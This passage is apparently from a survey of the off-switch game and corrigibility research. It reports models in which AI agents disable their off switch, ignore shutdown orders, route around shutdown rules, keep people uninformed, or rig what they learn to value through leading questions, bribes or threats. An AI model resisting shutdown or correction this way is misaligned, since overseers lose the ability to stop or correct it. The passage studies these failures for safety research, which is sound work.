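The limit follows from Bayes' rule. Before the agent proposes A, it gives H1 a probability of 0.8 and H3 a probability of 0.2. If the person presses in a quarter of the good cases, a press is four times as likely under H3 as under H1, which offsets the agent's initial 4-to-1 odds in favor of H1. After a press, H1 and H3 are equally likely and A has an expected value of 0. If the person pressed in more than a quarter of the good cases, the agent would still expect A to be good after a press, so it would do better to disable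 the switch beforehand.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derived a general rule for such cases. They proved that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and the person's chance of deciding correctly in each case. Waiting is at least as good as acting if

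P(bad) · P(press if bad) · L ≥ P(good) · P(press if good) · G,

where G is the average gain from a good action and L the average loss from a bad one. The left side is the harm that the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit that the person's mistakes destroy. In the running example, if the person also fails to press in half of the H3 cases, the left side falls from 2 to 1. The agent then tolerates wrongful presses in only 12.5 per cent of good cases.

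Game theory normally assumes that every player is rational. To fit a fallible person into it, Wängberg and colleagues treated someone who decides correctly 90 per cent of the time as a rational player with a 90 per cent chance of wanting the best outcome and a 10 per cent chance of wanting the worst. Benavoli and colleagues object that a person who tries to minimise their own utility is unrealistic, but this player is only a mathematical device. The person has just two choices, so every mistake is the choice that minimises utility, and the formula is correct whatever caused the mistake. Their more serious objection is that the robot in this version never learns anything about the person's preferences.

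Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They call such a person noisily rational, and use the formula

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is close to 0, the person hardly ever errs. If it is very large, the person might as well toss a coin. When β is 5, the person lets the robot go ahead 88 per cent of the time if U is 10, but only 55 per cent of the time if U is 1. In the running example, waiting is worth about 6.8 when β is 5 and about 5.3 when it is 10. The agent therefore defers to the first person and disables the switch to keep it from the second. It changes its choice when β is about 7.2, where the person makes the wrong decision 20 per cent of the time.

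A second theorem gives the incentive for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(override).

Here π′(U) is the rate at which the person becomes more willing to let the robot go ahead as U increases. An override is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person's decisions track U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if overrides happened at random.

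The table below shows how the two terms trade off when μ is 10. For simplicity, it uses a slightly different model of error, similar to that of Benavoli and colleagues, in which the person misjudges U by a random amount drawn from a bell curve and presses if the misjudged value is negative.

| Robot's uncertainty (σ) | Δ if the person never errs | Δ if the standard error is 10 | Δ if the standard error is 20 |
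|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.04 | −1.26 | −2.71 |
| 10 | +0.83 | −0.20 | −1.66 |
| 20 | +3.96 | +3.18 | +1.68 |

The robot with a σ of 20 defers to all three people, while the other two robots defer only to the person who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has accurate information about what it should do, and the toddler would be a poor judge of any problem with its driving. They think it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

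Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence, even though greater uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer. They modelled a designer who programs a robot for an unknown customer. The robot receives a noisy estimate of what its action is worth to that customer, and the designer can make it treat the estimate as less reliable than it is. When the robot also has to choose which of several actions to propose, excessive doubt makes it choose badly. The loss grows with the number of actions, so exaggerating doubt sacrifices the most value in the most versatile systems.

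### Learning preferences before deciding whether to ask

In these versions of the game, the robot's beliefs about U are given. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the robot forms those beliefs by learning from a person's choices. Benavoli and colleagues developed this version further in December 2025. In a signalling game, one player has private information and sends a message, and the other player acts on it. In the off-switch version, the person knows their own utilities, and the message is a set of comparisons, such as "I prefer this option to that one".

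In one example, an employee has to decide whether to refund a customer immediately, refuse, or ask the customer to send the product back for inspection. A customer-service assistant studies the employee's past preferences and looks for something better than the employee's current choice. It can then carry out its suggestion, leave the current choice in place, or let the employee decide.

To learn from the comparisons, the robot uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives a probability distribution over whole utility functions. The robot is most certain about options similar to those the person has already compared. Benavoli and colleagues proved that its best choice depends on whether any uncertainty remains and whether the person makes mistakes:

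| | Robot has no uncertainty | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Person never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is best |
| Person sometimes errs | Deferring is never best | Deferring may be best |

This agrees with Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' results, but the robot's uncertainty now comes from a working learning method. Benavoli and colleagues reached similar conclusions with a person who can't tell apart options of nearly equal value, rather than one who chooses at random. They also proved that the person in that version can't gain by sending misleading comparisons, because the robot is trying to maximise the person's utility.

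Benavoli and colleagues also examined what happens if communication carries a penalty. A robot with no uncertainty then never defers, even to someone who never errs. An uncertain robot defers only if it expects the person's decision to improve the outcome by more than the penalty for asking. They advise people who want to keep their supervisory role not to penalise a robot for asking. Many users would find that hard to follow, since an assistant that keeps asking for permission takes up their time.

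In 1,000 simulations, the robot received 30 comparisons from a person who sometimes erred, and its estimates of the person's utilities were computed in four ways. One method produced a single best estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and the robot that used it never deferred. The other three kept an exact or approximate probability distribution, and robots using them made similar decisions to one another, sometimes deferring. All the robots learned from the same data, but some deferred because they also kept track of how wrong their estimates might be.

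### Assistants that people can correct

The off-switch game is a very small assistance game, like the delayed-revelation game in the previous section. Researchers long considered larger ones too hard to solve, because the assistant has to plan while unsure of the goal and needs an accurate model of how people behave. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) makes progress on this problem by giving efficient methods for a person and an assistant to each learn to play nearly optimally over repeated rounds.

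In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The pair gains one point for each correct change to a block and loses one for each incorrect change.

The researchers first tried the learning algorithm PPO. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from planning, which PPO has to learn together. A neural network predicts the goal and the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan. With a simulated person, the assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179.

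In one study, human players rated the Minecraft assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human expert and 4.0 for the expert. They were impressed by how the first assistant learned from corrections. If it had built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest. It was treating a correction as evidence about the whole plan, much as the robot in the off-switch game treats a press of the switch as evidence about its action. But the Minecraft game has no off switch, so the study doesn't test whether such an assistant would let somebody stop it.

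In another experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the shared reward with one that counted only the assistant's own changes, to give PPO a clearer signal. They warn that this could be dangerous, because without the shared reward the assistant may have an incentive to stop the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. They also found that simulated people who acted almost optimally poorly predicted what real players did, while models trained on recordings of players did much better. This is a reason to doubt that an assistant could safely treat every human decision as the choice of a rational person.

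Whether people can correct an assistant can depend on how it interprets their corrections. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a game in which a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The first shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, and then the robot places the last one.

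Suppose the person wants the first shape, but the robot starts out 80 per cent confident in the second. The person places a block at the side. A robot that interprets this literally assumes the person chose as if working alone. Someone who wanted the first shape would have to start at the side, while someone who wanted the second would be equally likely to start at the side or on top. The side block is therefore twice as likely under the first shape, which raises that shape's probability from 20 per cent to only 33 per cent. The robot puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. If the person had built on top, the robot would have added a block at the side and completed the same wrong shape. If the robot starts out more than two-thirds confident in the wrong shape, nothing the person does can correct it.

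Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution is a robot that assumes people choose their actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would do best to place a block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the first shape. If the person is perfectly rational, this robot builds the right shape whatever it believed at the start, and the person loses nothing by signalling, because the block is correct anyway.

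The second robot depends on people knowing how it will interpret them. Someone who wanted the second shape but gave no thought to signalling might start at the side, and the robot would then finish the wrong shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to such worries that their robot responds more strongly to what people do, which gives them more control over the result. This helps users who learn its conventions, but the paper tests it only by calculation, without human players or an off switch. The literal robot fails without resisting correction. It shares the person's goal and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but under its model of people, their actions are too weak as evidence to overcome its initial confidence.

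## When an uncertain agent stops deferring

In the off-switch game, an agent leaves its switch working because it believes the person knows something it doesn't about whether its action is good. If it loses that belief, rightly or wrongly, it stops deferring. It may have ruled out the truth from the start, expect to learn the answer without the person, or have information the person lacks. Or it may follow decision rules under which free information isn't always worth having. All of this can happen to an agent that only wants what is best for the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building such an agent is itself a difficult open problem.

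### A prior that leaves out the truth

Suppose that in the running example H3 is true, so A and B are both harmful, but the agent starts with a probability of 0.5 for each of H1 and H2 and 0 for H3. Its prior is misspecified because it gives no weight to the true utility function. The signal then points to A, which makes the agent certain of H1. When the person presses the switch, the agent can only conclude that the person has made a mistake. If it can disable the switch, it does so and takes action A, expecting a utility of +10 but producing −10.

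A prior can also give the truth too little weight. Let h be the probability that the agent gives to H3, with the rest split equally between H1 and H2, and let w again be the fraction of good actions that the person wrongly stops. Disabling the switch and following the signal is worth 10 − 20h, while deferring to a person who always presses under H3 is worth 10(1 − h)(1 − w). The agent therefore does at least as well by deferring only if

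w ≤ h / (1 − h).

When h is 0.2, the agent tolerates wrongful presses in 25 per cent of good cases, as before. When h is 0.01, it tolerates them in about 1 per cent, and when h is 0 it tolerates none.

A tiny probability is much better than zero, because evidence can raise it. Suppose the agent gives H3 a probability of 0.001 and the person wrongly objects to 10 per cent of good actions. After the signal, the agent puts the odds against H3 at 999 to 1. Each objection is ten times as likely if H3 is true, so three independent objections bring the odds to about even, and a fourth makes them about 10 to 1 in favour of H3. If h is 0, no number of objections makes any difference. This calculation requires the objections to be independent, and they may not be, because someone who has made a mistake once may repeat it.

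Bayes' rule only moves probability between hypotheses that an agent already considers, so designers would have to separately add the ability to notice that one is missing and look for it. Some defenders of value learning expect a good reasoner to do this. In their view, it should suspect that it has missed a hypothesis if people it thought it understood are obviously frightened and keep trying to stop it. But an agent that expects people to make mistakes can explain away many objections before it finds them surprising.

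Carey (2017) showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a single wrong sign in a program can have the same effect. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for assistance games. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction and shutdown by the people responsible for it.

In Carey's game, a person orders a robot to take either a safe action or a risky one, and the robot decides whether to obey. The safe action is worth 1. The risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 90 per cent of games the robot has the correct reward function. In the other 10 per cent, a sign error makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever it learns about the person, because under its reward function that action is always worth at least 2. It therefore loses 50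 in 5 per cent of all games, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. Even if the person gives the best possible orders, the average payoff is about −1.

Suppose the person can also order the robot to shut down, for a reward of 0, once it has started the risky action. The faulty robot ignores this order because it expects at least 2 from carrying on. A hard-coded rule to obey every shutdown order helps. The person orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot starts the risky one anyway. Working robots earn 1 and faulty ones earn 0, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach the risky outcome without passing the point where the rule applies, the faulty robot does so, and the average is negative again.

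Carey tried to remove the incentive for this detour by rewarding shutdown. A large reward makes every robot shut down, including the working ones. A reward equal to what the robot would have earned by carrying on makes it indifferent, so the faulty robot accepts shutdown if the detour leaves it slightly worse off, but takes the detour if it can gain something by it, such as a new use for the button's parts. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being free of errors. The alternative would be a small separate module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that can override everything else and that the system has no incentive to remove.

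### Richer models and more obedient robots

Designers can reduce the danger by giving a robot a more complex model of people's preferences than they think it needs. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order in each round and may disobey it. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which could include speed and price, and the robot estimates the weights from the person's orders.

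If the robot considers the right features and the person sometimes errs, the robot's best policy does better than blind obedience. In the long run, the robot obeys only orders that are best for the person. The less rational the person is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, though it also takes longer to learn what the person wants.

In the simulations, robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the right features, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed.

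A small example from the paper shows how a model can rule out an order altogether. A robot considers two features and has three actions, which score −1, 0 and 1 respectively on both features. However the features are weighted, the first or the last action is at least as good as the middle one, so a robot that maximises its estimate never has a reason to prefer it. If the middle action were shutting down, the robot would treat every order to shut down as a mistake.

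Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period and checks, for each one, whether it would have obeyed if that order had been its only evidence about the person. A robot that estimates the weights by the method used in the study will almost always follow a first order if any weights could explain it. If the robot would often have disobeyed, that suggests its model is missing something, so it keeps obeying after the trial. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, the test improved the results of robots with missing features and did not harm those of the others.

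Carey replied that the test relies on other parts of the robot working properly. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both as "a". It sees the person choose "a" every time, concludes that it predicts the person perfectly, and then does the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot has passed the test and will ignore every later order to shut down.

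*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such agents' ability to disregard people is a feature, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a bug, as Carey argues. It is a feature only if the robot's model can represent what the person actually wants. Thorstad suggests that an agent would ignore emphatically stated human preferences only if it were badly confused about them or largely unconcerned with them. Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way, but early tests are likely to reveal an error like its reversed sign. An agent whose model omits H3, however, behaves perfectly until H3 is true, so tests in which A or B is the right choice would never expose the omission.

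### Fully updated deference

An agent with a good prior can also stop deferring if it learns so much that it can learn nothing new from the person's decision. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the agent in the running example can get the signal and detect H3 by itself. If it disables its switch, it expects 8, like any agent that will learn everything. If it leaves the switch with a person who wrongly stops 5 per cent of good actions, it expects 0.95 · 8 = 7.6. The figure is below 8 for any fallible person and reaches 8 only if the person is perfect, in which case the agent neither gains nor loses by keeping the switch.

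Yudkowsky adds that the agent already has a reason to avoid being switched off if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act without people. Suppose the agent still has its original probabilities, and the person presses the switch before it has proposed anything. The person always presses under H3 and presses in 10 per cent of other cases, so the press raises the probability of H3 from 20 to about 71 per cent. If the agent will never be able to detect H3, it accepts the shutdown, because A and B now have negative expected values even with the signal. But if it will soon learn everything, staying on is worth 0.29 · 10, or about 2.9 units of utility, and it would give up almost that much to stay on, even though it agrees that the person is probably right to press.

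According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this limit themselves. An agent that can get the same information elsewhere may prefer to disable its off switch, learn the information, and only then decide.

In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander describes an agent that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer tries to switch it off, it infers that blue paperclips were wrong. If it picks one of the other two theories, it has a 50 per cent chance of being right. Letting itself be switched off is better than guessing if people would achieve, without it, more than half of what the right theory could deliver. But the agent would do better still to stay on, ask people for their favourite colour and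 then carry on without deferring to them again. If its real goal is paperclips in that colour, the outcome is terrible for people, even though the agent consulted them.

Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* warns that a sufficiently advanced agent might take its programmers apart to learn everything about them. A reader asked whether it would still do so if most of the utility functions it considered treated nearly every drastic act as a disaster. Such an agent would have good reason to move cautiously at first, but only until it knew which acts were safe by the standards of its own prior.

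Making the agent believe that it can't learn any more doesn't solve the problem. An agent accepts shutdown for people's sake only if it expects them to do well according to the right utility function after it is gone. For that to happen, their behaviour must depend on which function is right, so the agent could learn about the function by watching them. An agent that believes their behaviour reveals nothing has little reason to think that they would do better than it could.

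### The dispute over whether this is a problem

Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, objected to the argument, and Alexander published the objections with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell thought the problem in the paperclip example was a bad prior, because the agent must have assumed that people wanted the universe tiled with paperclips in one of three colours, and given every other goal zero probability. Russell added that a prior could leave out the true utility function and still be good enough. If it included a function whose pursuit gave people 99.9 per cent of the achievable benefit, they would probably be far better off than they would be unaided. Russell also pointed out that staying on to observe is an action people might object to, for instance if the agent was blocking a railway line. An uncertain agent would therefore ask first, unless it was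 sure that observing was harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises the average of the utility functions it still considers possible. Yudkowsky expects this average to be far from what people value under any learning rule that anyone knows how to state. A perfect rule would produce a machine that nobody needed to switch off, but if the programmers left out one line of code, the machine wouldn't let them put it back. Alexander didn't side with either view, and thought the two sides disagreed mainly about whether an agent could end up with a model of human values that nobody could correct.

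Russell's 99.9 per cent measures how well people fare when the agent acts on its utility function, not how closely that function resembles theirs. Suppose H2 is true, and an agent has the right values for Off and B but thinks A is worth +11. It is right about two of the three outcomes, but it does A, which is actually worth −10. A learning rule can be accurate about most outcomes and still fail if it overestimates a single bad one.

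According to a later defence of utility uncertainty, if an agent's prior includes the true utility function and the agent updates correctly, it is right to resist shutdown when it expects to do better than people would without it, and people should want it to stay on. On this view, the remaining dangers are a misspecified prior and competitive pressure to build agents that are good at acting rather than at judging how much they know.

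One sceptic accepts much of this analysis but thinks it overlooks why people wanted deference. Many researchers expect to get the prior wrong, and hoped that with a correctable agent they wouldn't need to get it right. Uncertainty about utilities doesn't remove that need, because with enough evidence the agent acts on whatever its learning rule implies. The sceptic allows that the approach could still work for a while, if agents remain far from having that much evidence or if research on human judgement advances quickly enough to keep improving the learning rule.

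Others don't mind if deference ends. They argue that it makes no sense to want a rational agent to keep accepting corrections once it understands what people want better than the people correcting it do, and that nothing is lost if the values it has learned are right. A contributor to *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, an online discussion, doesn't find the problem compelling either, but agrees that uncertainty about utilities matters only while the agent has something left to learn.

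This view is correct if the learned values are right, but people have no easy way to check whether they are. An agent that has correctly learned H1 and an agent that has wrongly ruled out H3 both expect +10 from doing A, and both treat a press of the off switch as a mistake. The switch is meant to protect people from the second agent.

Jeremy Gillen argues in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* that an agent will remain correctable only if its belief that it may be flawed survives everything else it learns. If the agent consults an overseer only when it thinks the overseer knows more, the overseer eventually becomes irrelevant. Gillen notes that a toy prior that never changes on one point is easy to write, but that building one into a general reasoner, which has to become confident about many other things, would be an impressive achievement. Arbital describes the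 same aim of building an agent that accepts that its whole formula for learning from people may be wrong, and doesn't treat this as one more uncertainty to average over.

### Games with several rounds

An agent can have a reason to ignore a shutdown command long before it knows as much as the person. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to many rounds, so the agent can propose one action after another. If the person rejects the first proposal by telling the agent to shut down, the agent learns that this action was bad, but another action might still be good. It therefore stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round and makes a new proposal.

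In the running example, suppose the agent has no signal and proposes A. A perfectly rational person tells it to shut down, which rules out H1 and leaves H2 with a probability of two thirds and H3 with one third. If the agent stays on and proposes B, its expected utility is 6.7, compared with 0 if it shuts down.

Freedman and Gleave found a simple fix in letting the person say "wait" as well as "shut down". Someone who wants B then responds to the proposal of A with "wait", so an order to shut down means that H3 is true, and the agent has no reason to stay on.

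The repair assumes that people judge proposals correctly. They are less likely to do so as plans grow longer, which gives the agent more reason to disregard their judgments. Designers could have the agent ask about one small step at a time, but a household robot that asked permission to pick up each mug would be nearly useless. A commenter on the post also doubted that small steps are always safer to judge, since people approving the individual bits that a computer sends over the internet would have no idea what they were approving.

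Freedman and Gleave take some comfort from how their agents fail. The agents usually pause or wait for more information, and are unlikely to carry out the action the person has just rejected. This might prevent an immediate catastrophe, but it doesn't help people who want to turn the agent off to repair or replace it.

### When the machine knows things that the person doesn't

In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues study a machine with private information. The person is still perfectly rational and has the same payoffs as the machine.

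In one of their examples, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has code for the job that works properly on only one of the versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the payoff from running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

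| Person's computer | Legacy code (for 1.0) | Modern code (for 2.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, its question doesn't reveal which code it has. A person with version 1.0 would get −1 on average by agreeing, so they refuse. A person with version 2.0 would get +2 on average, so they agree. The average payoff over all four combinations is 1.

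The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1. When the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern, and agrees only if the computer runs version 2.0. Running the code then yields +5, and refusing yields 0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. The assistant bypasses the person half the time, although it shares the person's goal and the person never makes a mistake.

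Garber and colleagues show that an agent can defer less when people are better informed. In a variant of the example, the system may be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code may be type X or type Y.

| Person's computer | Type X | Type Y |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best to ask about both types. The person then agrees only for version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the person can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type X without asking and ask only about type Y. If it always asked, a person with version 1.0 would refuse both types, and the average payoff would be 7/6. Running type X without asking raises the average to 4/3, because the pair gains 1 from type X on version 1.0 and the person can still refuse type Y on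 that version.

More communication can reduce deference for the same reason. Any new information, whether the person observes it or the assistant sends it, lets the pair choose more precisely the circumstances in which they act. The best choice available may require the assistant to ask less often. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the assistant send one more kind of message can take it from always asking to almost never asking.

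If the assistant can describe everything it has observed, it can always leave the decision to the person without any loss. In the file-deletion example, it would tell the person which code it had, and the average payoff would be 2. But if the person instead tells the assistant which version the computer runs, the assistant can make every decision alone and also average 2. Full communication therefore removes the informational reason for bypassing the person only if the assistant shares its information with the person.

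Real people may not think about what the assistant's question implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who ignores this, and find that giving such a person more information can lower the payoff. The assistant could then have an incentive to keep the person less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that avoiding shutdown to maximise a payoff function may be worrying even though the person gets the highest possible payoff in all these examples, because the function may not capture everything people care about. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples.

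One response is to give the agent a reason to defer that does not depend on whether it or the person knows more. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi) gives an agent separate utility functions for deference, preserving access to the switch, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. These are ranked so that no amount of success at the task can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in the single-round partially observable game. Deferring in this way may lose the person something, such as the extra 0.75 in the file-deletion example.

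### Agents for which information isn't always valuable

Neth argues that real machines may not meet the conditions of Good's theorem on free information or of the similar off-switch theorem.

Good's theorem is about agents that maximise expected utility. Some decision theories instead give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and designers might prefer them for machines that ought to be careful. Such an agent can rationally avoid free evidence because the evidence might be misleading.

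The theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts that an advanced agent would be, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general and any physical system can malfunction. In the running example, the agent with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 expects 4 if it does A now and 8 if it waits for the signal. Suppose that with probability r it will misread the signal and do the opposite of what it should, which is worth −10 under every hypothesis. Waiting is then worth 8 − 18r, so the agent does better by doing A now if r is above about 22 per cent.

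Neth's last objection applies even to an agent that satisfies all of Good's conditions. In the example of Rob and the hotel, suppose that Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice, and that her answer misrepresents her preference with probability ε. She might misspeak, lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear. Booking without asking is worth 40, and deferring to her answer is worth

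0.9 · (1 − ε) · 45 − 0.1 · ε · 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob therefore does better by booking without asking if ε is above about 1.2 per cent. In the earlier version, where the range was −40 to 60, the threshold is about 31 per cent.

This doesn't contradict Good's theorem, because deferring isn't the same as learning. If Rob could hear Alice's answer and then do as it liked, hearing it would never make Rob worse off. With ε at 2 per cent, Rob would book the hotel whatever she said. Deferring is worth slightly less than 40 because Rob can't ignore her answer.

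One reasonable objection is that Rob should override an unreliable answer if it has good grounds for confidence. Neth agrees that this may be acceptable if Rob's prior is sensible. But the off-switch game was supposed to spare designers from specifying a correct reward function, and specifying a correct prior is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes that safety proofs with strong assumptions may not apply to real machines, while those with weak assumptions don't prove very much.

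Neth also gives an example with higher stakes, in which Rob carries out a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange. High stakes don't by themselves make an agent less likely to ask. Suppose a plan has a 99 per cent chance of being worth 50 and a 1 per cent chance of being worth −2,000. Acting without asking is worth 29.5. Deferring to someone who answers wrongly with probability ε is worth 49.5 − 69.5ε, so the agent should ask even if the answers are wrong 28 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises expected utility goes ahead without asking only if it gives too little probability to the disaster or underestimates how bad it would be, so the danger in this example comes from its prior.

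### How the prior, the person and the agent's ability combine

The earlier limit on wrongful presses can be extended to an agent that sometimes detects H3 by itself. Let d be the probability that it does so when H3 is true, and assume that it never gives a false alarm. Let m be the probability that the person fails to press when H3 is true. If the agent's failures and the person's are independent, an agent that has detected nothing does at least as well by deferring if

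w ≤ (h / (1 − h)) · (1 − d) · (1 − m).

The table shows the largest share of wrongful presses that the agent tolerates if the person never fails to press under H3.

| Agent's initial probability of H3 | d = 0 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.9 | d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 25% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The prior determines h, and it is the source of failure in Carey's faulty robot and in Milli and colleagues' robots with missing features. The person determines w and m, which cover ordinary mistakes as well as Neth's misleading signals. The agent's ability determines d, and fully updated deference is the case where d reaches 1. The formula omits private information, which also tends to grow with ability because a more capable machine may have more sensors and compute faster. The formula doesn't cover agents that avoid information, because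 it assumes that agents maximise expected utility.

Designers can widen the prior and supervisors can become more careful, but d tends to rise as developers build more capable systems. If h was right, an agent with a d of 1 no longer needs the person but still turns itself off under H3. If h was 0, the agent never had a reason to defer to a fallible person, and greater ability only makes it better at bypassing the switch.

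## Agents that can influence what they learn to value

An agent in the off-switch game can ignore a person's answer, but it cannot change what the answer will be. Agents that learn from people will often be able to influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, when to ask and how to word the question. If an agent treats the answer as settling what it should value, it may prefer one answer to another before it hears either.

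### Having values before the lesson

Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* was an early proposal for agents that learn their utilities instead of being given a finished utility function. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard argued for learning human values statistically, because people cannot adequately describe them with rules. He also warned that such an agent might corrupt the source of its rewards, for instance by making people easier to please. To prevent this, he proposed judging outcomes by the values people hold at a different time, such as before the agent could change those values.

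Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, explained why learning values is different from learning facts. An agent that wants to know whether it will rain gains nothing from a false forecast. But an agent that is about to learn what to value already has some values, and these can give it a reason to avoid learning new ones or to influence which ones it learns.

In Armstrong's example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should bake cakes or cause deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth 1 if it is the right thing to produce. If the agent acts without asking anyone, it causes the deaths, because their expected value is 0.5 · 3 = 1.5 and the cake's is 0.5. It could also ask a person first and do whatever the person says is right.

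A badly designed agent would judge the results of asking by its present, divided values. Half the time it would bake a cake, worth 0.5 by those values, and half the time it would cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, less than the 1.5 it would get by causing the deaths without asking, so it doesn't ask. A better-designed agent judges each result by the values it will have after asking. Asking is then worth 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 3 = 2, so the agent asks.

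The better design still fails if the agent can predict the answer. Suppose it knows that the person will say "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while not asking leaves its values divided and is worth 1.5, so it doesn't ask and causes three deaths. If it could instead make three cakes or cause one death, it would ask, and would give up some utility to hear "cake". Armstrong calls this motivated value selection. A capable agent could get the answer it wants by choosing whom to ask, waiting until people are tired, asking leading questions, or using bribes and threats.

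Bayes' rule prevents the same thing from happening with facts. An agent that knows what evidence it is about to see should already have updated on it, so it can't expect its probabilities to move in a particular direction. Armstrong proposed a similar rule for values, "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function u and action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

The agent can learn a great deal under this rule, but no action changes what it expects to conclude on average.

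The rule is too weak. Suppose either cake or death is easier to produce, and the agent will find out which before it acts. It can then make three of the easier one or one of the harder one. If it asks nobody about its values, it makes three of the easier one, worth 1.5 on average. If it asks, a reliable person will tell it that the harder one is right, and it will make one of those, worth 1. Cake and death each keep a probability of one half, so the agent obeys the rule but avoids asking. Armstrong therefore required the equation to hold given any fact the agent might learn, but he did not know how to build an agent that satisfies this and suspected that the requirement might be too strict to be useful.

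### Which parent to ask

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, gave these problems general definitions. They describe a learning process as a rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions, given everything the agent has done and observed. The process is *uninfluenceable* if those probabilities have the form

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h),

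where R is a reward function, h is the agent's history and μ is an environment, a full account of how the world would respond to each thing the agent might do. The environment then determines which reward function is right, or how likely each is to be right, and the agent's actions affect only how much it finds out.

A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy doesn't affect the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might end up with. Otherwise it is riggable.

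In one example, a child will become either a banker or a doctor and can ask one parent which to be. The child adopts whatever goal that parent names. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child already believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from mother | Chance of "banker" from father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but on either career with equal probability | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
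| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

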